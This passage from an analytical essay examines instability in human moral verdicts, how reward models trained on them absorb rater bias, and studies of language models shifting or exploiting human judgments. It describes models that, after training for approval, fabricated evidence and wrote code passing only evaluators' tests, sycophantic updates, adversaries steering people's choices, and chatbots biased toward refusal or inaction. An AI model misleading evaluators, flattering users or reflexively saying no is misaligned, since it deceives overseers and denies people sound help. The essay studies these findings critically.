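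Knobe's claim about groups is more disputed. In *Demographic Differences in Philosophical Intuition*, Stich and Machery (2023) call an earlier version of it seriously mistaken and based on a misleading picture of the research. In *Difference and Robustness in the Patterns of Philosophical Intuition Across Demographic Groups*, Knobe accepts that some studies find significant differences between groups, but he finds the results surprisingly similar even there. Similar percentages in two groups, or in one group at two times, do not show that individuals' judgments are stable.

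In the blog post *Priming Effects Are Fake, but Framing Effects Are Real*, Knobe (2025) compares framing to a visual illusion. He can look at both versions of the disease problem and feel that the sure program is right in one, that the gamble is right in the other, and that the right answer must be the same in both. All three intuitions persist even though he knows they conflict. This plausibly explains why knowing about framing effects did not protect philosophers from them, and it suggests that we should not expect the effects to wear off. It does not make them any smaller, because someone who sees only one version will still give a verdict that depends on its wording.

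### Everyday conduct

The car sale is one of the few everyday situations in Demaree-Cotton's table, and its 22-point gap is close to her average, so an ordinary setting does not guarantee a stable judgment. But the gap is in participants' answers to a subtle question, whether it is worse to lie to a friend than to a stranger. It does not show that order changed anyone's mind about whether Nick's lie was wrong.

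Rehren compared verdicts on dilemmas with questionnaire answers, which are only indirect evidence about everyday conduct. His study did not vary the wording, and agreeing with a general statement is different from judging what a colleague or neighbor did.

The overall size of the instability would depend mainly on what share of people's verdicts concern acts they disagree about. Suppose a tenth of verdicts concern acts on which people are evenly split, and the rest concern acts that 99% condemn. A single change of wording would then shift verdicts by an average of 1.4 percentage points if d is 0.22, or 3.2 points if d is 0.50. If half of verdicts concern evenly split acts, the averages are about 5 and 11 points. None of the experiments recorded which acts people judge in daily life, so we do not know which mixture is closer to the truth.

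## What a system trained on human verdicts learns from their errors

A set of preference comparisons records which of two outputs each rater chose, but not why. One rater may have chosen the more helpful answer, another the one with the more reassuring wording, and a third might have chosen differently a week earlier. Developers train the reward model to predict all these choices from a single score for each output. The effect of the raters' errors then depends mainly on whether they are noise or bias.

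### The Bradley-Terry model

Developers usually train reward models with a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Each output A has a score r(A), and the probability that a rater prefers A to B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of r(A) − r(B), which turns any difference into a probability. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. If A scores one point higher, it is 73%, and if A scores two points higher, it is 88%.

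Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. For each pair, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. The penalty is 0.13 if that probability was 88% and 2.13 if it was 12%, so confident mistakes receive the largest penalties.

The formula allows for disagreement among raters. If 73% of them choose A, the best fit scores A one point higher and treats the other 27% as chance. But it has no separate term for the reason behind a choice.

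### What noise and bias do to the scores

Suppose raters would choose A over B with probability p, but random slips reverse a share e of all choices. The share of recorded choices that favor A is then

(1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = 1/2 + (1 − 2e)(p − 1/2)

The slips multiply each preference's distance from 50% by 1 − 2e, where e is the flip rate. With a flip rate of 20%, a preference of 88% becomes 73%, and one of 73% becomes 64%. At any flip rate below one half, the better output still wins and stronger preferences remain stronger, so the ranking comes out the same with enough ratings. At a flip rate of 20%, a developer needs roughly 2.8 times as many ratings to detect a weak preference. At a flip rate of one half the comparisons contain no information, and above it the order reverses.

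More ratings do not help with a shared bias. Suppose every rater responds to an output's quality, q, and also to some feature that should not matter, f, which gets half as much weight. The feature might be reassuring wording. The probability of choosing A is then the logistic function of

(q(A) − q(B)) + 0.5(f(A) − f(B))

The scores that fit these choices best are q + 0.5f. If two outputs are equally good but one is two units higher in the feature, 73% of raters choose that one, and the reward model scores it one point higher, as if it were one point better.

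This happens only if the bias depends on a feature of the outputs. If raters favor whichever output is on the left and the developer assigns positions at random, each output benefits equally often, so the bias acts much like noise.

### Choosing the best of 100

Developers use the reward model's scores to select or train the system. Suppose a system writes 100 outputs and the developer keeps the one with the highest score, q + 0.5f. Quality (q) and the feature (f) are independent, and each follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

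1. The variance of the score is 1 + 0.5² = 1.25, so its standard deviation is 1.12.
2. The highest of 100 random draws from a bell curve is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning score is about 2.51 × 1.12 = 2.80.
3. Quality contributes 1 of the 1.25 units of variance, or 80%, so on average it accounts for 80% of the winning score, which is 2.24.
4. The other 0.56 comes from the feature. Since the feature counts for only half, its own level is 1.12.

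The winner is therefore about 2.2 standard deviations above average in quality and 1.1 above average in the feature. Selecting on quality alone would have given 2.5 and 0. The bias reduces the gain in quality by about a tenth and raises a worthless feature to a level that only 13% of ordinary outputs exceed.

Quality still rises because it has twice the weight of the feature and the two do not conflict. If the weights were reversed, the results would be too, with quality at 1.1 and the feature at 2.2, and selection would still be better than picking at random.

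Quality can fall if it is negatively correlated with the feature. With a weight of 2 and a correlation of −0.7, the winner would be about 0.7 standard deviations worse than the average output. Selection can also fail if the feature sometimes takes extreme values. If one of the 100 outputs has a feature value of 20, its 10-point bonus guarantees that it wins, even if its quality is ordinary.

The danger is greater in RLHF than in this example because training changes the system instead of picking from its usual outputs. Suppose each extra unit of the feature lowers quality by 0.3 units. The score still rises by 0.2 per unit, so training keeps adding the feature. After ten units, the score is 2 points higher and quality is 3 points lower.

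### When a system can exploit an error

A system exploits an error when the error wins approval for outputs that would not otherwise deserve it. This doesn't require any intention to deceive, since training on approval can be enough. It does require three things:

- The error is systematic, so that the same feature wins approval again and again.
- The system controls the feature.
- The judge does not notice the feature's influence, and so does not correct for it.

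| Source of error | Systematic? | Under the system's control? | Unnoticed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | Yes, though the size varies widely | Yes, because the system writes the text | Usually, and knowing about framing did not protect philosophers |
| Order | Yes for some cases, such as Footbridge before Switch | Partly. It can order the points within an answer, but not the outputs that a rater sees | Usually |
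| Outcomes | Yes, toward harsher verdicts after harm | Rarely the luck itself, but often the description of what happened | Often for a single case, less often when people compare a lucky and an unlucky one |
| Missing reasons | No, they do not push verdicts in one direction | It can supply reasons that the judge lacks | Often |
| Noise | No | No | Usually |

The effect of wording is the clearest example of an error in human verdicts that a system trained on them can learn from. Outcomes matter less because luck averages out over many decisions, but a system that reports on its own work may influence which results a rater hears about.

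When raters cannot give reasons for their verdicts, their other errors are harder to catch, though the lack of reasons is not exploitable on its own. A rater who cannot say why she prefers an output is unlikely to notice that its wording persuaded her.

Noise doesn't meet the first two conditions, but a system could still benefit from it by trying repeatedly. If a reviewer wrongly approves a harmful request 10% of the time, at random, a system that submits it seven times has a 52% chance of at least one approval.

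### Swapping the raters' choices

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether raters notice when somebody changes their recorded choices. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of AI responses. After half of the choices, a new page showed a single response under a heading identifying it as their choice, and asked them to explain why it was better. On four of these pages, it was the response they had rejected.

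Participants did not report the swap in 91% of the 200 cases, and 39 of the 50 never reported one. One participant had chosen an answer that traced Lucifer's name "morning star" to the planet Venus. The page then showed the rejected answer, which called Lucifer itself a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

This extends choice blindness from moral surveys to comparisons of AI text, but 91% is too high an estimate of how many people were fooled. Only 21% of the explanations clearly drew on the swapped response. Another 35% mentioned details found only in the response the participant had originally chosen, and 36% were too vague to classify. Many participants may have remembered their original choice and either not read the new page carefully or not bothered to object.

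The swap also came after participants had chosen, whereas ordinary rating work records the rater's original choice. The experiment shows that asking raters to explain their choices would catch few recording errors, but not that 91% of raters' original choices are unreliable. A more direct reason to worry about the data is that participants agreed with earlier raters' recorded choices on only 56% of the pairs.

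Developers could use language models as judges instead, so Wu ran a similar test on 15 of them. After a model had chosen a response, the experimenter calmly referred to the other one as its choice. Nine models accepted this false claim in at most 1.5% of cases, and the other six in 4% to 33%. To reject the claim, some models relied on their own earlier explanation, which was still in the conversation. When Wu had the models choose without explaining, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 52%. Most models gave in far more often to open pressure. When the experimenter said that the other response was much better and asked the model to reconsider, the median model switched in 91% of cases.

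### Swapping the labels

Wu also trained reward models of two sizes, one with 86 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and one with 2 billion. Wu used about 160,000 comparisons from a public dataset by the AI company Anthropic and swapped up to half of the labels at random before training. The average gap in score between chosen and rejected responses halved when Wu swapped about 16% of the labels for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one.

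Pairwise accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the rater's choice gets the higher score, changed little. For the smaller model, it dropped by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of the labels swapped and 4.5 points with 30% swapped. Wu warns that developers who check only accuracy would miss the damage.

The Bradley-Terry model predicts this pattern. Random flips shrink the gaps between scores but preserve their order, and accuracy depends only on the order. For weak preferences, a flip rate of e multiplies the gap by about 1 − 2e, so the gap should halve at a flip rate of 25%, which lies between Wu's two figures. Halving every gap still leaves the best output with the highest score, but it weakens RLHF, where developers usually balance the score against a penalty for changing the system too much.

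Wu's 16% and 33% are errors added to a dataset that already contained the original raters' noise, so they can't be compared directly with how often people change their minds. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants repeated 68% of their choices between AI answers. If the other 32% were all reversals, the flip rate was 20% per choice, since two such choices differ 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of the time. That 20% is ordinary noise, which does not by itself put a dataset near Wu's levels.

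Noise in the labels can bias the scores as well as shrink the gaps, at least in a reward model of this size. The correlation between a response's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them swapped. With half swapped, the labels contained no information about quality, but the scores still tended to rank responses by length. As the labels became less informative about quality, length accounted for more of the variation in scores.

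It also mattered which labels were wrong. Wu compared swapping the 30% of labels where the reward model's scores were furthest apart with swapping the 30% where they were closest. The smaller model disagreed with the original about which response was better in 23% of test pairs after the first change and 40% after the second, nearly as many as when half of all labels were swapped at random (44%). Wu finds this worrying because unstable choices tend to be close calls, as they were in the kidney experiments. But Wu reversed every label in the group, whereas a rater who can't decide is closer to flipping a coin, which would reverse about half of them. That would make the labels on close pairs uninformative but wouldn't teach the model the opposite order, so hesitant raters probably do less harm than the experiment suggests.

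A final test resembled selecting the best of 100 outputs. A language model wrote 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, and each reward model picked the one it scored highest. Wu then scored the picks with the reward model trained on the original labels. Their improvement over a random response fell from 0.335 points to about zero as the share of swapped labels rose to half. The reward models' own scores still rose as they had more responses to choose from, so a developer looking only at those scores would have seen improvement even when there was none.

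The zero was inevitable, because swapping half the labels at random makes them uninformative. The 0.335 figure is also inflated, because the original reward model scored its own picks. Wu did not run full RLHF, and notes that developers' reward models are usually much larger and may tolerate more noise.

### Omission bias and saying "no"

Researchers can also give a language model moral cases directly and check whether irrelevant changes alter its verdicts. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) did this with GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, and compared the models' answers with those of a representative sample of 285 Americans. They found two biases in the models, both stronger than in people.

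The first is omission bias, the tendency to favor doing nothing. In stories that set self-interest against helping others, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, the models chose the altruistic option about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant doing nothing.

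The second is a yes-no bias. A model might answer "no" when asked whether to leave a meeting to help a roommate, and "no" again when asked whether to stay in the meeting, thereby recommending both options. In everyday conflicts adapted from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", people's answers to such opposite questions differed by 4.6 percentage points on average, compared with 9.8 to 33.7 points for the four models.

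To look for the source of the biases, the researchers compared three versions of Llama 3.1. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* that both biases were strong in the version fine-tuned as a chatbot. They did not appear in the pretrained version, which had not been fine-tuned, or in Centaur, a version fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments.

Imitation of people is therefore a poor explanation for the biases. The pretrained version had learned from human writing, and Centaur from human choices, but neither showed them. People also had little yes-no bias to imitate. A more plausible explanation is that raters like cautious advice, and a cautious answer to "Should I do this?" is often "no". Selection could then turn a mild preference into a strong habit, just as it made the worthless feature more common in the example of 100 outputs.

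The experiment did not test that explanation. Chatbot training usually includes written examples of good answers as well as preference comparisons, so comparing finished models cannot show which step caused the biases. The pretrained version had no training in answering questions, so its answers might have been erratic enough to hide a bias. Cheung and colleagues say only that the biases "likely" come from fine-tuning models as chatbots.

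Maier told Dolan that asking people how good a model's responses are is not enough to detect these biases. That seems right, because the bias lies in how two answers relate, and a rater who reads one cautious "no" can't tell that the model would also have said "no" to the opposite question.

### What a "no" measures

Several papers from 2026 re-examine these biases, some with newer models. When the options are "yes" and then "no", a model that answers "no" rejects what the question proposes, but it also produces a particular word and picks the second option. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) separated these three influences by asking whether a model approved or opposed the proposal, changing which option came first, and replacing "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B. Ten models in 23 configurations gave 1.35 million answers about moral dilemmas. Huang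 measured each influence on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no effect.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning off, had a yes-no bias of −0.91, close to the maximum in favor of "no". The word itself accounted for −0.70 and its position for −0.21. With neutral labels, the model had no clear tendency to accept or reject what the question proposed, so a test that counted each "no" as disapproval would have badly misread the model.

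GPT-5.6-Luna, with reasoning off, had the opposite problem. Its yes-no bias was only −0.08, so it would have passed an ordinary test. But with neutral labels, its tendency to affirm whatever the question proposed was +0.42. It leaned toward approving when asked if it approved and toward opposing when asked if it opposed. Reasoning changed these tendencies but did not reliably remove them.

When the models stated their decisions in their own words instead, those decisions agreed well with separate ratings of each option (a median correlation of 0.87). So the models had fairly stable views on these dilemmas, but the yes-or-no format obscured them. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, had already found that changing "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could alter models' answers, and concluded that earlier findings about their moral judgments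 did not hold up.

In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that the 13 dilemmas in the earlier research on omission bias were too few, and re-examine the bias with 218 pairs of scenarios they wrote. In one pair, a driver has hit a deer, which lies suffering on the road. In the first scenario, a friend will kill it painlessly if the driver asks. In the second, the friend is about to do so unless the driver objects. A model that answers "no" both to asking the friend and to stopping the friend has chosen inaction twice, leaving the deer to suffer in the first scenario and letting it be killed in the second.

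The eight models did this in 6% to 55% of the pairs. Larger models did it less often than smaller ones of the same family (11% against 49% for Llama 3.1). Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest rate, but it chose action in both versions of 23% of the pairs, so it was not the most consistent model. Asking models to state a moral principle before answering reduced omission bias on average, though it also made some favor action.

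In these scenarios, the answer "no" always means inaction. A model that tends to choose the word "no" would therefore appear to have omission bias even if it had no preference for inaction, and Huang's results show that this tendency can be very strong. The figures also describe hard cases, because Lee and colleagues selected scenarios on which simulated philosophers disagreed. Doing so raised the average rate to 30%, from 17% for randomly selected scenarios. The study did not compare models at different stages of training, so it does not show whether fine-tuning causes the bias.

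### Order, mood and pressure

Language models also show order effects. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, asked five models which of two wrongs was worse, such as physical harm or disloyalty, using six sets of cases for each model. Swapping the order of the two wrongs changed how a model ranked the wrongs, or whether it ranked them consistently at all, in 26 of the 30 sets. Averaging each model's answers hid this instability, and four of the five models then seemed to have a consistent ranking, with physical harm as the worst wrong and disloyalty as the least bad. The models answered without reasoning first, and reasoning might have made their verdicts more stable.

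Some small models respond to irrelevant emotional text far more than people respond to incidental disgust. In Shaw, Hahn and colleagues' *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026), unpleasant stories placed before a clear-cut moral choice made one small Llama model over 30 percentage points less likely to choose the moral option. Neutral and pleasant stories also made it less likely to do so, and most of the drop did not depend on the stories being unpleasant. GPT-4.1, a larger model, was unaffected in several of the tests.

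Telling a model that experts or most people favor an answer can also change its verdict. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (Kim and Flanigan, 2026) reports that nine models followed misleading pressure on moral questions 37% of the time, and helpful pressure equally often. On factual questions, they followed helpful pressure more often than misleading pressure (40% against 32%). Kim and Flanigan conclude that models can't tell good moral advice from bad. The result shows that many models are easily swayed, but it is weak evidence about whether they recognize good moral advice, because their original moral answers matched the answer key only 50% of the time, no better than guessing. If a model's answers are unrelated to the key, pressure toward the key and pressure away from it should work equally well.

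### Whether models are more biased than people

The evidence that models are more biased than people is strongest for yes-no bias, where all four models in the 2025 study exceeded the human figure. It is weaker for omission bias, which varies greatly between models and was not measured in people on the larger set of scenarios.

In other comparisons, models and people differ more in what shifts their judgments than in how much they shift. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, added details to dilemmas that might justify breaking a moral rule, and compared 22 models with 132 people. Most of the models' average shifts were between 5 and 15 percentage points, and the people's were between 8 and 12. But most models responded most strongly to statements about the benefits of breaking the rule, while people responded most strongly when the person in need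 was a relative or friend. Many people would consider such details morally relevant, so these shifts are not necessarily errors.

Comparing a model with a group of people can also mislead. If a group is evenly split, a small push changes only the verdicts of people who were close to the dividing line, so the average moves a little. A single model may give nearly the same answer every time, and if it is close to the line, the same push can move it from almost always "yes" to almost always "no". A gap of 34 points in one model and 5 points in a group therefore does not show that the model is seven times as biased as a typical person. Researchers would need a within-subject design to find that out.

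When a thousand people give advice, their differences partly cancel out, but a thousand users who ask the same model a question with the same wording will tend to get the same mistake. A model that turned out to be steadier than people would not necessarily be a better judge, because a model that approved of cruelty under every wording and in every order would pass all of these tests. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) argue, in the words of their title, that *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*.

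## Evidence that AI systems can exploit or shift human verdicts

To exploit errors in moral judgment, an AI system would have to learn what influences people and then use it to win verdicts it would not otherwise get. Experimenters have mostly tested these two abilities separately. In some experiments, a system learned to influence people who were not making moral judgments. In others, people changed their moral judgments, but the experimenters had instructed the system to argue for one side.

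### Learning to steer choices

*Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020) is an early demonstration that a program can learn to steer people.

1. They train a neural network on records of people doing a task until it can predict what a person will choose next. This network stands in for people, who are too slow to practice on.
2. They train a second network, the adversary, against the stand-in. The adversary controls part of the task, such as which choices earn a reward, and training reinforces whatever makes the stand-in behave as the experimenters want.

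The adversary then faced real people. In the first task, participants repeatedly chose between two squares on a screen and saw a smiling face if the choice earned a reward. Before each choice, the adversary decided which squares would give a reward. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the whole task, so neither square was better, but its goal was to make people prefer one of them. The 157 participants chose that square 70% of the time.

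Simulations showed that the adversary did this by placing rewards on the target square when the person was likely to choose it. It also used up the other square's rewards when the person was unlikely to choose that square and so unlikely to see them.

In the second task, participants had to press a key when they saw a common symbol and hold back when they saw a rare one. The adversary controlled only the timing of the rare symbols. The 139 participants made an average of 11.7 errors, compared with 9.5 when the timing was random.

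The third task was an investment game with ten rounds. In each round, the participant received 20 units of money and decided how much to give the adversary, the experimenters tripled that amount, and the adversary decided how much to return. An adversary trained to earn as much as possible repaid generously at first, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. The method can also serve good ends, since Dezfouli and colleagues trained another adversary to make the two players' earnings as equal as possible, and it narrowed the gap between them.

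Each adversary relied on habits specific to the decision-maker it was trained against. In simulation, an adversary trained against the human stand-in got a simple learning algorithm to choose the target square only 55% of the time, compared with 73% for an adversary trained against that algorithm.

None of these tasks involved a moral verdict, but in the first, participants drew a sensible conclusion from a misleading sample of results. A reviewer who judges a system by its outcomes might be misled in a similar way if the system showed her only its successes.

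*Attractor Inversion*, a 2026 follow-up by George, Iyer and colleagues, examines the two simpler tasks with a network small enough for researchers to see how it works. The paper concludes that the adversary changes people's general tendencies instead of influencing one choice at a time. People's initial tendencies predicted their susceptibility (a correlation of −0.60), and 36% resisted. If George and colleagues measured susceptibility as the change from a person's starting point, some negative correlation would appear anyway, because an error that understates the starting value also overstates the change. They suggest that auditors could fit such a network to each user's records and look for unusual drift.

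A system can also learn to exploit people's trust through what it tells them. In *Learning to Lie* (2026), an AI assistant joined teams of three people in a trivia game. It learned a model of how their trust in it changed and used this to lead them to worse group decisions. Trivia questions have right answers, though, and the researchers had given the assistant the goal of harming the team.

### Approval without correctness

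Developers normally train chatbots to win approval, not to harm users. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training for approval alone makes a system misleading. They used two small language models. One answered two-choice questions about long passages and argued for its choice, and the other wrote programs.

The researchers compared each model before and after RLHF. For the questions, they tried two reward models, one trained on judgments of similar arguments and one on people's general preferences between chatbot answers. For programming, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests. This imitated how people had checked programs in a pilot study.

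Then 35 experienced readers and 10 engineering and computer science students judged whether the outputs were correct. The readers had three minutes per question, and the students had ten minutes per program. The table shows how often they were wrong and how often they accepted a wrong output (a false positive).

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | All errors, before and after RLHF | False positives, before and after RLHF |
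|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% and 58.5% | 41.0% and 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% and 48.2% | 46.7% and 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% and 45.7% | 29.6% and 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but the outputs were hardly more often correct. In the first row, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time on questions with two possible answers, which is worse than random guessing.

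The evaluators used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after RLHF, and they spent slightly longer on the programs after it, so they had not become careless. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for being correct instead, correctness improved and the models' wrong outputs misled people far less often. This suggests that the problem was the flawed reward, not RLHF itself.

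After RLHF, the question-answering model defended wrong answers more consistently and invented more convincing evidence. In one case it made up economic statistics about open-access publishing, and the evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. The model also picked out fragments of the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and made fewer of the mistakes that evaluators usually look for. One of its programs passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 27% of the full test set, compared with 58% for the program it wrote for the same problem before RLHF.

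These models were small even for 2024, and the evaluators had little time. Even before RLHF, the evaluators were wrong about 40% of the time on the questions, so they could barely check the answers. The experiment therefore shows what can happen when judges struggle to tell good outputs from bad ones. Judges often have the same difficulty with moral advice, but it has no agreed answer key, so researchers could not measure false positives in the same way.

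### Telling people what they want to hear

Sycophancy is the tendency of a system to agree with its users or flatter them at the expense of accuracy. Wen and colleagues cite earlier findings that people approve of sycophantic, assertive or long answers even when they are flawed. Sycophancy can easily meet the conditions for an exploitable error, because people often like agreement, the system can supply it, and a flattered user may not realize why she likes the answer. The risk could be especially high in moral advice, where the person rating the answer often has a stake in it because it concerns her own conduct, as when she asks if she was right to stop speaking to her brother.

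In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, a few days after releasing it, because the update had made the model too eager to please. OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Users in small trials before the release seemed to like the new version. OpenAI was explaining its own mistake, and several things changed at once, so its account is weaker evidence of the cause than a controlled experiment. But the episode shows that user approval can mislead developers about a system that millions of people use.

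### Reversing a verdict with an argument

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl reported in 2023 that ChatGPT gave inconsistent advice on moral dilemmas and that the advice influenced users' judgments. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues, 2026), a language model generates arguments against a moral verdict that a person has already given.

The experiment at Kobe University had 130 participants, 56 aged 19 to 28 and 74 aged 65 to 83. They judged Switch and Footbridge on a six-point scale with no neutral option. An experimenter then reminded them of each answer and showed them a video of ChatGPT writing an argument for the opposite view. Participants read the argument aloud and judged the case again. Everyone who had taken the same side on a case saw the same argument. 32% of participants reversed their verdict on Switch and 37% on Footbridge.

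The Footbridge result is surprising because verdicts on that case hardly depended on whether people had judged Switch first. Nearly three-quarters of the participants had rejected the push, so most of them were reading an argument in favor of it. Tamura and colleagues had expected the strong feelings that Footbridge arouses to make people harder to persuade, but found no significant difference between the cases. An explicit argument may change people's verdicts even when considering a similar case first has little effect.

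Some participants would have changed their answer without any argument. In Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's retest, 10% of people reversed their verdict on Footbridge after a week. That is far below 37%, so noise probably explains only a small part of the result, though the retest's scale had a neutral midpoint that made reversals less likely. The Kobe experiment had no group that judged the cases again without an argument, so we can't say exactly how much of the result is noise. It also didn't include arguments from a person, so it doesn't show that ChatGPT's were unusually persuasive. A 2025 meta-analysis by Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel found no consistent difference in persuasiveness between people and language models.

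Participants may also have felt that the experimenter wanted them to change their answers. The researchers explained afterward that the AI had not found participants' first answers wrong, perhaps because they expected that some people had thought it had.

Older participants reversed their verdicts somewhat more often, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). Most of them had never used a language model, so age is hard to separate from unfamiliarity with the technology. People who had found a case difficult were more likely to reverse their verdict on it. General trust in AI made no significant difference, so asking people whether they trust AI would be a poor way to find out whose verdicts it can change.

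### How long the changes last

Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, tested whether a chatbot's arguments have a lasting effect on people's moral judgments or only briefly change what they say. They built two chatbots on GPT-4o, one that argued from moral rules and one that argued from consequences. In their first study, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later, each person discussed the same dilemmas with one of the chatbots, chosen at random, and judged each dilemma again after discussing it. Two weeks after that, they judged all 20 alone again.

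In half of the dilemmas, a harmful act does more good than harm. In the other half, a similar act does too little good to justify the harm. Researchers use both halves to estimate how much weight a person gives to consequences (U) and to rules against harm (D). If *b* is the share of harmful but beneficial acts that she rejects, and *n* is the share she rejects among those that do too little good, then

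U = *n* − *b* and D = *b* / (1 − U)

Someone who rejects half of the beneficial acts and 90% of the others has a U of 0.4 and a D of 0.5 / 0.6, or 0.83. A person who cared only about consequences would reject none of the beneficial acts and all of the others, so her U would be 1 and her D would be undefined.

Immediately after the conversations, people who had talked to the rule-based chatbot gave more weight to rules (d = 0.90) and less weight to consequences (d = 0.98) than people who had talked to the consequence-based one. Two weeks later, the differences were 0.53 and 0.73. The first had shrunk by about two-fifths, though Lyu and colleagues call the decline slight.

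Random week-to-week changes cannot explain the differences that remained, because they should affect both groups equally. But the last round used the same 20 dilemmas, so participants may have remembered the answers they gave after talking to the chatbot. New dilemmas would have better tested whether people had adopted a principle or only a set of answers. Even if they had adopted a principle, their reasons for doing so may not have been sound. People in the firefighter experiment also kept most of a belief after learning that the evidence for it was worthless.

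Shorter conversations also seem to have an effect, at least at first. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 53 people in Hong Kong rate eight wrongs, such as a manager promoting a relative who does her job badly, from 1 (not immoral) to 9 (extremely immoral). After each rating, participants talked to a chatbot for five minutes. In four conversations, the chatbot discussed the case and was instructed to make the person more lenient if the first rating was above 5, and stricter if it was below 5. In the other four, it discussed something unrelated, such as whether cats or dogs make better pets. Forty-seven participants rated the cases again about two weeks later.

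| Condition | First rating | Right after the conversation | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Unrelated conversation (47 people) | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.4 |

The immediate changes are fairly convincing, but regression to the mean complicates the follow-up. If a participant who would usually rate a case 6 happens to choose 8 the first time, her next rating will probably be lower, with or without a chatbot. The chatbot always argued toward the middle of the scale, which is the same direction that regression to the mean pushed ratings. This effect doesn't show up in the table's results for unrelated conversations, because they combine high first ratings, which tend to fall, with low ones, which tend to rise.

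Teng and colleagues therefore separated the high and low first ratings. When the conversation was unrelated, cases first rated above 5 kept their ratings during the session, but these fell significantly over the next two weeks. The ratings that the chatbot had lowered stayed about the same over that time. The researchers conclude that the chatbot's influence lasted and grew stronger. The results do not support the claim that it grew stronger, because the gap between the two conditions narrowed. Some of the influence may well have lasted, and the best test would be to compare the total change in cases that started equally high.

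The experiment also does not show how much of the immediate change came from the chatbot's efforts to persuade. Participants spent five minutes thinking about the case in one condition and about pets in the other, and reflection alone might make ratings more moderate. A third condition, in which the chatbot discussed the case without taking sides, would have separated the effect of persuasion from that of reflection.

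Teng and colleagues also conclude that participants did not notice the influence, because the participants found the persuasive chatbot about as likable and convincing as the neutral one. This is weak evidence, since people can like someone they know is trying to persuade them.

### From dilemmas to policies

In Lyu and colleagues' second study, 274 Americans judged the dilemmas alone or after talking to one of the chatbots. They then considered 11 new policies, including legal euthanasia, compulsory vaccination, restrictions on guns and tougher interrogation of terrorists. Those who had talked to the rule-based chatbot gave more weight to rules (d = 0.77) and less to consequences (d = −0.75) than those who had no chatbot. A mediation analysis linked the greater weight on rules to weaker support for nearly all the policies and less willingness to vote for any of them. No such effects appeared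 for the consequence-based chatbot.

Lyu and colleagues think the chatbot made people more reluctant to approve any change that might violate a moral rule. The chatbot did not simply make them more liberal or more conservative, since the policies come from both sides of politics. But the analysis estimates only how much the chatbot affected support by changing the weight people gave to rules. It does not show that people who had talked to the chatbot supported the policies less overall than people who had not. Participants also answered in the same session, so we do not know whether the effect would have lasted.

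Cheung and colleagues found that several language models favor doing nothing. If talking to such models also makes people more reluctant to act, a bias that no developer intended could spread to many users. The bias would spread without winning the system any approval, so this would not be exploitation. The two studies used different models and measures, and neither tested both whether a model has the bias and whether talking to that model passes it on to people.

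### Persuasion and exploitation

People who change their verdict after hearing an argument may have learned something from it, as Horne and Livengood say of people who revise a verdict after considering another case. Tamura and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment cannot distinguish reasonable changes of mind from conformity or undue influence. Difficult cases produced more reversals, but this does not help distinguish them, because people should be more open to arguments about hard questions and are also easier to push across the midpoint.

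To demonstrate exploitation, an experimenter would have to show that something irrelevant changed the person's verdict. The invariance test could do this by having the chatbot give everyone the same reasons while the experimenter varied only its wording, its confidence or the order of its points. If the verdicts still differed, the reasons could not be the cause. In the three chatbot studies of 2026, participants who reached different verdicts had heard different reasons, so the results cannot separate the effect of the reasons from the effect of their presentation.

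One-sided arguments are harder to classify. Lyu and colleagues randomly assigned people to chatbots, and the two groups ended up almost a standard deviation apart on both measures. Each person may have responded sensibly to what they heard, but whoever chose the chatbot could predict which way that person would move, without telling them anything false. The adversary in the two-square game had the same kind of power when it controlled which rewards people saw.

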